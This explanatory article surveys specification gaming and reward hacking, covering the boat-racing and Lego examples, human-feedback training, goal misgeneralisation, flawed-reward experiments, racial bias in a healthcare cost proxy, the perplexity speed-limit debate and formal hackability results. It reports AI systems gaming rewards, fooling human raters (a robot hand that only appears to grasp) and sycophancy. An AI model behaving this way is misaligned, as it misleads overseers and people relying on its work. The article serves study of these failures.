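# When AI systems meet the stated goal and miss the intended one: proxy measures, misled feedback and proposed remedies

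## Goals, measures and outcomes

Specification gaming is behaviour by an AI system that does well on a task's stated goal but misses what the people who set the task wanted. Researchers also call it reward hacking, mostly when it arises in training. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) gathered around 60 examples in *Specification gaming*. The problem exists because people cannot give a machine their intentions directly. Instead, they give it a proxy, which is something a computer can work with, such as a game score, a user rating or a set of software tests, and a training procedure shapes the system to do well on it. The intended objective is what people want, whether or not anyone has written it down.

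In the best-known example, the AI company OpenAI trained an agent, a program that acts in some environment, to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners in 2016. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the result. Most players take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would still reflect the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to return just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players.

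The boat example follows a common pattern in this subject. People start with an intention (win the race) and turn it into a measure (the score). The measure provides feedback on the system's behaviour, and training changes the system to improve that feedback. Finally, somebody judges whether the outcome is what they wanted. Nothing between the choice of measure and that final judgement refers to the intention. The boat's training worked by the standard of the score, but it failed for anyone who wanted the boat to run the race. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a clever loophole is good news for someone who only wants to know whether an algorithm can maximise a given score.

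### Reward and policy

OpenAI trained the boat by reinforcement learning. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the image on the screen, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. The rule that picks actions from observations is the policy, which in current systems is a neural network with very many adjustable parameters. An untrained policy acts more or less at random. The training algorithm lets the policy act, adds up the reward that followed, and adjusts the parameters so that actions leading to more reward become more likely. It repeats this many times.

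The everyday sense of "reward" can be misleading, because an agent need not want its reward or even represent it. The reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to change the policy. Training keeps behaviour that scored well, regardless of why it did.

### Feedback from people

Video games come with a ready-made reward, but someone has to design one for a robot that scrambles eggs, and a formula based on the robot's sensor readings is likely to leave something out. People can often recognise good performance even when they can't define or demonstrate it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this ability as the basis for a training method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*.

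The agent first acts for a while, and the method cuts its behaviour into clips of one to two seconds. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, or marks them as equal, or declines to compare them, in which case the pair is dropped. A second neural network, the reward model, then learns to predict these choices. It assigns each clip a number r, and the Bradley–Terry formula, a statistical model from 1952, turns two such numbers into the chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B:

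P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The predicted chance that a person chooses clip A over clip B depends only on the difference between the numbers the reward model gives them. If the numbers are equal, the chance is 50 percent. A lead of 1 for clip A makes it about 73 percent, and a lead of 3 about 95 percent. In chess, the gap between two players' Elo ratings likewise gives the chance that one beats the other. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the chance the model gave to the clip the person chose, so a confident wrong prediction gets a much larger penalty than a confident right one. If that chance was 88 percent, the penalty is about 0.13, and if it was 12 percent, about 2.1.

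Human raters also make mistakes at some constant rate, even when one clip is obviously better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10 percent chance that the rater answers at random, so the predicted preference can never exceed 95 percent.

In the last step, ordinary reinforcement learning trains the policy, using the reward model's output as the reward. All the steps run at the same time, so people keep judging the agent's newest behaviour and their judgements keep the reward model up to date. People gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

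In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the same idea at OpenAI to GPT-3, a model that continues text. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the model learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs, and a reward model learned from the pairs. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the model to produce answers that the reward model scored higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model that had learned by imitation. The penalty was meant to limit overoptimisation, which means pushing a proxy past the point where further gains on it worsen performance on the intended objective. Raters preferred answers from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter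 GPT-3.

That project shows the gap between measure and intention. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time, and they had to guess what the writer of each prompt had meant. During training, the team told raters to put helpfulness first, but in the final evaluation it asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The reward model learned from the ratings given under the training instructions. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the method fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers.

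### Feedback from programs

A program can check some answers without a human judge, by comparing the final number in a solution with the known answer or testing whether a text obeys an instruction about its form. *Tulu 3* (2024) named training with such checks "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". In the reinforcement-learning step, it replaced the reward model with a checking function that gives 10 points for a correct answer and none otherwise. The training used about 30,000 mathematics problems and checkable instructions.

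The project's 8-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3 to 87.6 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but its average over a broad set of tests rose only from 64.4 to 64.8. That average tended to fall when the researchers loosened the penalty on drift.

A correct check can still be a proxy. A program that compares only final numbers gives full marks to a lucky guess with invented reasoning. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that every current source of feedback also reduces a many-sided objective to a simple score, including AI models that judge other models in place of people. Developers of the most advanced systems typically use human preferences and checkable answers in successive stages of training.

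### Goodhart's law

Economists and social scientists described this pattern long before it appeared in modern AI systems. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, wrote in a 1975 article on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Goodhart's law is now usually quoted in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The psychologist Donald Campbell argued from 1969 on that the more a social indicator counts in decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it. Steven Kerr's 1975 paper *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* blamed those who set the rewards, such as universities that hope for good teaching but reward publications. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, had already applied the concern to machines in 1960, warning that people had better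 be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want.

Goodhart and Campbell were writing about people, who know about the target and respond to it. The boat's training did not depend on such knowledge, since it only had to try many behaviours and keep those that scored well. Later writers distinguish four kinds of Goodhart effect, according to how the measure diverges from the goal.

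### Four failures that look alike

When a system scores well but the outcome disappoints, the fix depends on where in the loop the problem arose.

The simplest case is a wrong measure. Wang and colleagues call a proxy misspecified if it does not rank outcomes in the same order as the intended objective. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a boat circling in a lagoon scores higher than one that finishes the race. Krakovna and colleagues describe a block-stacking task in which researchers wanted a red Lego block on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it. Watching more closely would not have changed either score, because both were computed exactly as written.

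An AI system can also miss the intended goal because the person judging it is misled. One agent, trained on human comparisons to grasp an object, learned to hover its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The evaluator was applying the right criterion, but the camera view was misleading, and a second angle might have changed the verdict. Chatbots that win approval by agreeing with their users, which is known as sycophancy, also exploit weaknesses in human judgement.

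A system may also raise its score by changing the process that produces it, which is called reward tampering. Every specification exists physically somewhere, as code on a computer or as preferences in someone's head, and a system that acts in the world may be able to change it. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic system that nudges its users towards destinations that are easier to reach, which raises user satisfaction without improving the directions.

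In the remaining case, the system learns a different goal even though the measure is correct, the judge is not fooled and nobody has tampered with the scoring. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this in CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward matched what the researchers wanted. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end as skilfully as before. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in training, so the reward could not favour one goal over the other.

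Goal misgeneralisation is a different problem from a faulty measure. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) distinguish the objective designers have in mind, the objective they build into training, and the objective that best describes what the system does. Specification gaming comes from a gap between what designers have in mind and what they build in, whereas goal misgeneralisation comes from a gap between what they build in and what the system does. Google DeepMind's report *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the specification as incorrect in specification gaming and underspecified in goal misgeneralisation.

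To locate the fault, one can score the behaviour that went wrong, in the situation where it went wrong, with the measure used in training. The circling boat scores high, so the fault is in the measure, the judging or the scoring process. The CoinRun agent that runs past the coin scores nothing, so the error would have shown up in its score if the situation had come up in training.

A low score might also mean incompetence, and Shah and colleagues show how to rule that out. They studied an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which was a failure of competence. When they instead swapped the expert for a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept its skills but used them for the wrong goal. It followed the new partner expertly around the obstacles and kept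 collecting penalties, even though it could observe them.

The distinction matters because the fixes differ. Rewriting the reward would not help in CoinRun, where the reward was already correct. Langosco and colleagues instead varied the training, and found that placing the coin at a random spot in just 2 percent of the levels greatly improved the results. It is hard to predict which features of training need varying.

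Language models show the same failure. Shah and colleagues gave a model ten worked examples of arithmetic problems with exactly two unknowns, where it had to ask the user for the missing values. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it still asked, "What's 6?" *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which the training questions were multiple-choice with A as the correct option. The reward was accurate for those questions, but the model learned to choose answers by position.

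It is unclear how often this happens in practice, because researchers built many of the known examples on purpose. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied it more systematically, though only in toy mazes. They trained 108 agents to seek objects of a given colour and shape, most of them first on one object and then on another, and tested each agent on 276 pairings of objects. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that played no part in the second goal. If the same holds for other systems trained in several stages, a sound measure in the last stage does not by itself determine what the system ends up pursuing.

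Researchers do not use these terms consistently. Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralisation among the closely related names for reward hacking, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats reward tampering as a possible form of goal misgeneralisation. Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the specification, so on their reading a training environment in which a coin never moves is a specification error too. The test above still classifies most cases, provided someone knows what the feedback would have been. InstructGPT gave detailed advice when asked how to steal from a grocery store, and it is unclear how raters would have judged that answer. The model may have seen few such questions in training and carried over a habit of being informative, or the raters, who were instructed to put helpfulness first, might have preferred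 the answer. Shah and colleagues left the case open after asking one of the model's developers, who guessed that raters had been split.

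## Turning an intention into a measure

A city that wants self-driving cars to ease its traffic needs a formula to train them with. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) uses this example to distinguish three ways of getting the formula wrong.

In misweighting, the formula includes the right factors but gives them the wrong relative importance. The city might want short commutes and gentle acceleration, which keeps emissions down. If the formula gives acceleration too little weight, the cars will learn to save a few seconds by burning more fuel than the city would accept.

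An ontological error is using the wrong quantity to represent the right concept. Congestion, for example, could mean long commutes or low average speed. The two usually go together, but a handful of commuters stuck for an hour barely change the average speed on a busy road. Recommendation systems have the same problem when engineers care about users' well-being but can't measure it, so they count clicks or minutes watched instead. Pan and colleagues cite research that found YouTube's emphasis on watch time had harmed user satisfaction.

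A measure has an error of scope when it tracks the right quantity in too few places or over too short a time. If monitoring every road costs too much, the city might monitor only its highways, and the cars could then reduce the measured congestion by moving it onto local streets.

### An experiment with nine flawed rewards

By 2022 researchers had many anecdotes about reward hacking but little systematic evidence about when it happens. Pan and colleagues wrote nine deliberately flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks. They trained agents on each proxy, then scored the agents' behaviour with the true reward, which the training never used. To test the effect of greater capability, they varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, depending on the task.

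In one traffic task, cars from a slip road had to merge onto a highway. The intended objective was a short average commute, and the proxy was a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the cars they controlled on the slip road so that the far more numerous cars on the highway never had to brake. This raised the average speed but also lengthened the average commute, because the stopped cars made no progress.

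The epidemic task used a simulated population based on data from Austin, Texas. Each day the agent could tighten, loosen or keep the social-distancing rules. The proxy measure included public health and the economy but left out the political damage that restrictions can cause. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues scored this as worse, reasoning that strict rules can cause unrest when there are no visible signs of infection. A public health official might well prefer the larger networks' policy, so this case counts as a failure only for someone who gives political damage as much weight as the researchers did.

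The other two tasks were playing Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies along a river, and giving insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The table lists all nine proxies.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Kind of error | True reward as networks grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration counts for too little | Misweighting | No drop |
| Traffic | Lane changes count for too little | Misweighting | Sudden drop |
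| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Ontological | Sudden drop |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Scope | Sudden drop |
| Epidemic | Health counts for too little | Misweighting | No drop |
| Epidemic | Political cost is missing | Ontological | Sudden drop |
| Riverraid | Smooth flying counts for too little | Misweighting | No drop |
| Riverraid | Shooting carries a penalty | Ontological | No drop |
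| Insulin | Medical risk replaces cost to the patient | Ontological | Drop, but not a sudden one |

Misweighting lowered the true reward in one of four cases, and ontological errors did so in three of four. Nine hand-made rewards are too few to establish a rule, and the categories overlap. For example, leaving out political cost could equally be classed as misweighting, with a weight of zero.

Pan and colleagues call the sudden drops phase transitions. At some network size, the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour, as the merging cars did, and the true reward fell sharply while the proxy rose. These drops are the more worrying result because extrapolating from smaller networks would have given little warning of them.

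Size was not the only thing that mattered. The Riverraid proxy that undervalued smooth flying did no harm as networks grew, but longer training on it first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In the traffic task, letting the cars control their acceleration more finely left the proxy about the same and reduced the true reward. Greater capability did not always hurt, though. When the Riverraid proxy penalised shooting, larger networks flew more skilfully, survived longer and collected more points, which was the true reward. (Some agents on that proxy also found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could neither crash nor shoot.)

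Pan and colleagues tested whether the harmful proxies had little connection to the goal by running each policy 30 times and comparing its proxy and true rewards. In most cases the correlation was clearly positive, even for policies that had learned to exploit the proxy. It was negative only when average speed replaced commute time.

A simple model in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) helps to explain how a proxy can track the goal and still mislead. It splits the reward for an answer into two parts:

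r = αq + (1 − α)s

Here q is how likely the answer is to be truly acceptable, s is an irrelevant feature that the feedback happened to favour, and α is the share of the reward that depends on q. Suppose α is 0.8 and the irrelevant feature is length. A short answer with q = 0.9 and s = 0.1 gets a reward of 0.74. A long one with q = 0.7 and s = 1 gets 0.76, so training favours the worse answer even though most of the reward depends on quality. The paper also constructs a case in which training on human feedback lowers the share of acceptable answers, although the reward looked predictive before training.

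In real traffic or a real epidemic, it may be impossible to observe the true reward. Pan and colleagues therefore tried to detect bad policies without it. They measured how far a policy's choices differed from those of a trusted policy, a fairly small network whose behaviour people had found acceptable. The detectors worked well on some tasks and badly on others. On at least one task, each detector ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one less than 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

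### Missing terms and false assumptions

Pan and colleagues knew the flaws in their rewards because they had put them there. Designers usually discover such flaws afterwards, and the catalogue that Krakovna and colleagues maintain is largely a record of these discoveries. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the 2018 post that announced the catalogue, limits it to behaviour that is clearly a hack and not just a poor solution.

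The height reward that led a robot arm to flip a red Lego block left out two conditions. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the designers also needed the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. These conditions are easy to leave out because people take them for granted when they hear the word "stack".

Evolutionary algorithms have the same difficulty. These programs generate many designs, keep the ones that score best on a fitness measure, and vary them to produce the next generation. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2020) collected researchers' stories about them in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. In one, from 1994, the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures, selecting them for speed over the ground. He expected them to develop limbs or snake-like motion, but they became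 tall and rigid and reached high speed by falling over. The measure counted all movement, including what a creature gained by falling from its starting height. Sims fixed this by letting each body settle before measuring its speed.

Sometimes the formula is sound but the simulation has a flaw. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Some of Sims's swimming creatures twitched small body parts very fast, which built up errors in the physics calculation and propelled them at impossible speeds. Distance travelled would have been a reasonable measure in both cases if the simulated bodies had obeyed real physics.

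A real robot can't exploit a bug in a simulator, but Krakovna and colleagues argue that designers can make the same underlying mistake in the real world by relying on a false assumption, often without noticing it. For example, someone who sets a goal for a traffic-routing system may assume that the road network's software has no security holes, and a capable enough system might find one.

Designers can also be wrong about the system itself. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) assumes that people choose a reward by imagining what the agent will do with it. If they misjudge what the agent can do, or fail to think through the consequences, a reward that looks right to them will produce something they did not expect. In some cases, no reward gives the expected result both in the user's picture of the agent and in the agent's actual situation. The paper proposes that the agent treat the stated reward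 as evidence of what the user expected, and ask questions chosen to reveal the original intent.

### Rewards for progress

Designers can also introduce errors when they try to make learning easier. An agent rewarded only for finishing a task may never finish it by chance, and then it has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping.

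In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm used a shaping reward to train an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, rewarding it whenever it moved closer. The agent learned to ride in circles near the start, because it collected the reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing for riding away. Krakovna and colleagues explain the CoastRunners boat's behaviour in the same way, treating the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward that made circling the best policy.

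Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out in 1999 which added rewards are safe, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be any guess at how promising the state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Moving to a more promising state normally earns a bonus, and moving back costs a penalty.

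A task with three states shows the difference. The agent starts at A and can move to B. From B, it can return to A or move to the goal G. Reaching G earns a reward of 10 and ends the task. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

If the designer adds a plain bonus of 3 for every move from A to B, the best policy becomes never to finish. At B, finishing is worth 10. Going back and forth forever is worth about 14.2, because the next bonus is worth 2.7 (3 × 0.9) and each later one is worth 0.81 times the one before.

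With a potential of 3 for B and 0 for A and G, moving from A to B adds 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7 to the reward. Moving from B to either A or G subtracts 3. Starting at B, finishing is now worth 10 − 3 = 7, and going back and forth forever is worth −3. Without shaping, the two options were worth 10 and 0, so the gap is still 10 and finishing is still best.

The same thing happens in larger tasks because the extra rewards cancel. Each step adds γ times the potential of the new state, and the next step, discounted by γ, subtracts the same amount. In the long run, only −Φ of the starting state remains. The agent can't change where it started, so shaping changes every policy's total reward by the same amount.

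Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If an added reward depends on the agent's moves and does not have this form, there is some task in which every policy that is best with the added reward is suboptimal under the original one. A designer who knows the task well might still use such a reward safely, but has no general guarantee.

The theorem guarantees only that shaping preserves the original reward's ranking. If a designer rewards a robot for the height of a block's bottom face, the robot can earn that reward by flipping the block over. Adding shaping that satisfies the theorem will make it learn to flip the block sooner.

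### Medical cost as a measure of medical need

A measure can also go wrong when the people who chose it had good data and a model that predicted accurately. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) documents a case that affected real patients. US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra attention, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Many used commercial software to choose the patients. The software studied gave each patient a risk score, and the hospital in the study automatically identified the top 3 percent for its programme.

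The software did not use race as an input. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, because sicker people cost more on average. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so the software gave them lower scores than equally sick White patients. Among patients at the automatic cut-off, Black patients had 26 percent more chronic conditions than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the difference in cost to poorer access to care and to differences in how patients and doctors deal with one another, including lower trust.

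The model predicted cost well, and Black and White patients with the same score had similar later costs. An audit that compared predictions with actual costs would therefore have revealed little wrong. The disparity appeared only when the researchers compared scores with a separate measure of health.

To estimate how much this affected who got help, they simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

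Those figures describe an ideal correction, which requires already knowing how sick each patient is. To test what a better target could achieve in practice, the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data and changed only the quantity to predict. The highest-risk group was 14.1 percent Black when the model predicted total cost and 26.7 percent Black when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The algorithm's manufacturer found the same disparity in its national data on about 3.7 million patients. Working with the researchers, it tried a target that combined health with cost, and the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at the same score fell by 84 percent.

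Using cost as the measure was what Pan and colleagues call an ontological error, and replacing it removed most of the disparity without a new kind of model. The replacement, a count of the conditions in medical records, is also a proxy. Those records contain only conditions a doctor has diagnosed, so the count will still understate the needs of people who rarely see a doctor.

### Perplexity as a speed limit for AI

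Researchers found the flaw in the hospital's software after it was already in use, but in late 2026 AI developers had the chance to argue about a measure before adopting it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers use perplexity to compare their models and to help decide when to hold back. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea.

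Language models first learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. Perplexity measures how uncertain those predictions are. A perplexity of 2 means that the predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens. The pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and a lower loss is better.

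Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, so perplexity could work as a shared benchmark of general intelligence. Developers would commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the current method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Pachocki wants to keep models' capability from exceeding people's ability to oversee them, and perplexity would be a proxy only for the capability.

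One objection, which Davidmanheim (2026) raises in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, is that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 125. Their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8, so the second would seem much closer to a limit. Several OpenAI employees replied that the idea was not yet a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference would not be hard.

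Two weeks later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, raised more serious problems in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own loss curve, and called loss an excellent research tool, but pointed out that it doesn't account for the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining.

In the terms used for traffic, this is a large error of scope. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange, gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

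OpenAI's own figures support this. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that they show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Nearly all the company's progress in that period came from later stages of training. Mowshowitz still considers perplexity worth tracking, partly because pretraining has improved a great deal since GPT-5.3.

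Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily game a limit by changing the training so that the loss looks worse while the model is no weaker. Most specification gaming inflates a score, but here a company would benefit from a bad one. Researchers have had no reason to make their own loss look bad, so the good record of loss as a research tool is weak evidence of how well it would work as a limit. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but thinks perplexity is still harder to game than most alternatives.

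The third objection is that a limit would redirect effort. If it covered only pretraining, companies would put more work into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and Kaplan cites evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Limiting one imperfect measure could lead companies to train harder on many others. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also cites Anthropic's reply that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods. They might then advance quickly once the limit was lifted.

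Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three: the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what worries both companies and would catch a model like o3, but they are harder to measure consistently. Lorica observes that pretraining loss has remained informative while many tests of finished models have become obsolete. A limit based on capability tests would therefore need new tests as models improve, and developers would have to agree on them each time.

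## Whether a proxy can be safe to optimise

Critics of the perplexity proposal could name particular ways that measure might fail. It would be more useful to know, before any training, whether optimising a given proxy can do harm at all. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) stated this question precisely in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*.

They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if some change of policy raises the first and lowers the second. Let J(π) be the total reward that a policy π earns on average. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

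J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and improving the proxy can never lower the true reward. Skalse and colleagues deliberately left how training might get from π to π′ out of the definition, because researchers understand the path of training too poorly to rule any pair out.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, for an owner who values each clean room at 1 point. If the designer rewards the robot only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns 1 point on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen earns nothing and is worth 2. If the designer rewards both the attic and the bedroom but forgets the kitchen, the proxy is safe, because any increase in the proxy score gives the owner at least 1 point, and leaving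 the kitchen dirty loses the owner at most 1.

Rounding can be safe too. If the owner values the first two rooms at 1 and 1.5 and the kitchen at 2, a proxy that gives 1 point for each room never ranks a worse cleaning plan above a better one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy ranks cleaning the other two rooms above cleaning only the kitchen, even though those two rooms are worth only 2.5 together.

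### Why a small difference is enough

These cases are safe only because the robot must either clean a room or leave it. If it can also decide at random whether to clean a room, the proxy that omits the kitchen becomes hackable. A policy that cleans only the attic, and does so half the time, earns 0.5 on that proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner. A policy that cleans only the kitchen earns 0 but is worth 1.

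Skalse and colleagues proved that when a system can choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy and a true reward are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same total.

The proof rests on a simple fact about average reward, which is a weighted sum:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

The visit count F(s, a) is how often policy π takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. Total reward is therefore linear in the visit counts.

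Suppose a robot can clean an attic and a kitchen, and each policy is plotted by how often it cleans the attic (horizontal axis) and the kitchen (vertical axis). If cleaning either room is worth 1 point, policies of equal worth lie on straight lines. If the proxy gives 2 points for the attic and 1 for the kitchen, policies with equal proxy scores lie on steeper straight lines. Where two such lines cross, policies in the wedge between them score higher on one reward and lower on the other than the policy at the crossing. For example, cleaning the attic 10 percentage points more often and the kitchen 15 percentage points less often raises the proxy by 0.05 and lowers the true reward by 0.05. The wedge vanishes only if the two sets of lines coincide, in which case the rewards rank all policies either in the same order or in reverse order.

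Around any policy that can change a little in every direction, the same kind of small change exists, one that raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that this remains so even if we consider only policies that are already close to the best, or only policies that nearly always take the same action in the same state. They conclude that designers can't reward a narrow task and count on the reward never conflicting with people's wider values.

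### What finite sets of policies allow

The result is more favourable when the choice is among a fixed, finite set of policies. Skalse and colleagues state in their second theorem that if at least two of these policies have different visit counts, any true reward has a safe proxy that is neither constant nor a copy of the true ranking. The proof gradually changes the true reward into its opposite. Two policies must tie before they can swap places in the ranking. The reward at the first tie no longer distinguishes the tied policies but has not reversed the order of any pair, so it is unhackable.

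*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to this theorem, adding the condition that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, every difference in reward between two policies is a multiple of the same number, so when one pair ties, all pairs tie, and the proxy ranks no policy above another. In the simplest case, with just two policies, a proxy can favour the same one as the true reward, favour the other one, or treat them as equal. None of these is a safe proxy of the kind the theorem guarantees. With three or more policies whose visit counts do not all lie on one line, the original proof works.

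A developer who uses a benchmark to choose among a dozen finished models is working with a finite set. The theorem is of little practical help to that developer, because its proof starts from the true reward, which the developer does not have. It helps more that the set is small, since people can examine each model's work directly and check whether the benchmark has put any pair in the wrong order. They cannot do this for every policy that training could produce, because training can adjust a neural network's probabilities by tiny amounts. Some infinite sets of policies do permit safe proxies, but Skalse and colleagues did not find a general rule for which ones.

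### A possible reversal may be small or never occur

The hackability test is very hard for a proxy to pass. Suppose an owner values a clean attic and a clean kitchen at 1 point each, and the proxy gives 1.01 points for the attic and 1 for the kitchen. A policy that cleans only the attic, 50 percent of the time, gets a slightly higher proxy score than one that cleans only the kitchen, 50.2 percent of the time, although the owner should prefer the second. This reversal makes the rewards hackable, but the owner loses only 0.002 points on average. The policy with the highest proxy score cleans both rooms every time, which is exactly what the owner wants.

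Skalse and colleagues accept this criticism, writing that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts pairs of policies that would never arise in training. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes will not solve climate change by accident, so a dishwashing reward that ranks that outcome too low does no harm. They worry more about simple behaviour that is good but scores badly, because it could appear early in training and lead people to trust the proxy. Further training would then replace it with behaviour that scores better but is worse. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise notes that hackability does not show whether the trained policy will be beneficial or harmful, let alone catastrophic. Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed proxies, and only five led to a lower true reward as networks grew.

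Limiting a proxy's error limits the harm from optimising it. If the proxy's total for every policy is within some margin B of the true total, then switching to a policy with a higher proxy score can lower the true total by at most 2B, because the proxy can be at most B too high for the new policy and B too low for the old one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies similar reasoning to errors in an agent's predictions of how the world will respond to it. It ignores reversals (cases where the policy predicted to be better is actually worse) below a chosen size, and finds that the guarantee weakens quickly as the agent plans further ahead. Under the simpler of its two bounds, planning ten times further ahead allows reversals a hundred times as large.

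Such guarantees need a margin of error that holds in every situation. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that in many realistic cases a proxy is accurate in most situations but wrong by an arbitrarily large amount in some. It instead defines hacking relative to a reference policy, such as the system's behaviour before optimisation. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, which excludes absurd proxies such as the true reward with its sign reversed. Hacking occurs if the policy that maximises the proxy has a lower true reward than the reference policy.

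Under this definition, the test is whether optimisation left people worse off than before, which is closer to what most of them care about. A proxy can pass even if it ranks many pairs of policies in the wrong order. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a proxy corrected with feedback passes. However, the test depends on the policy that maximises the proxy, which nobody has before training.

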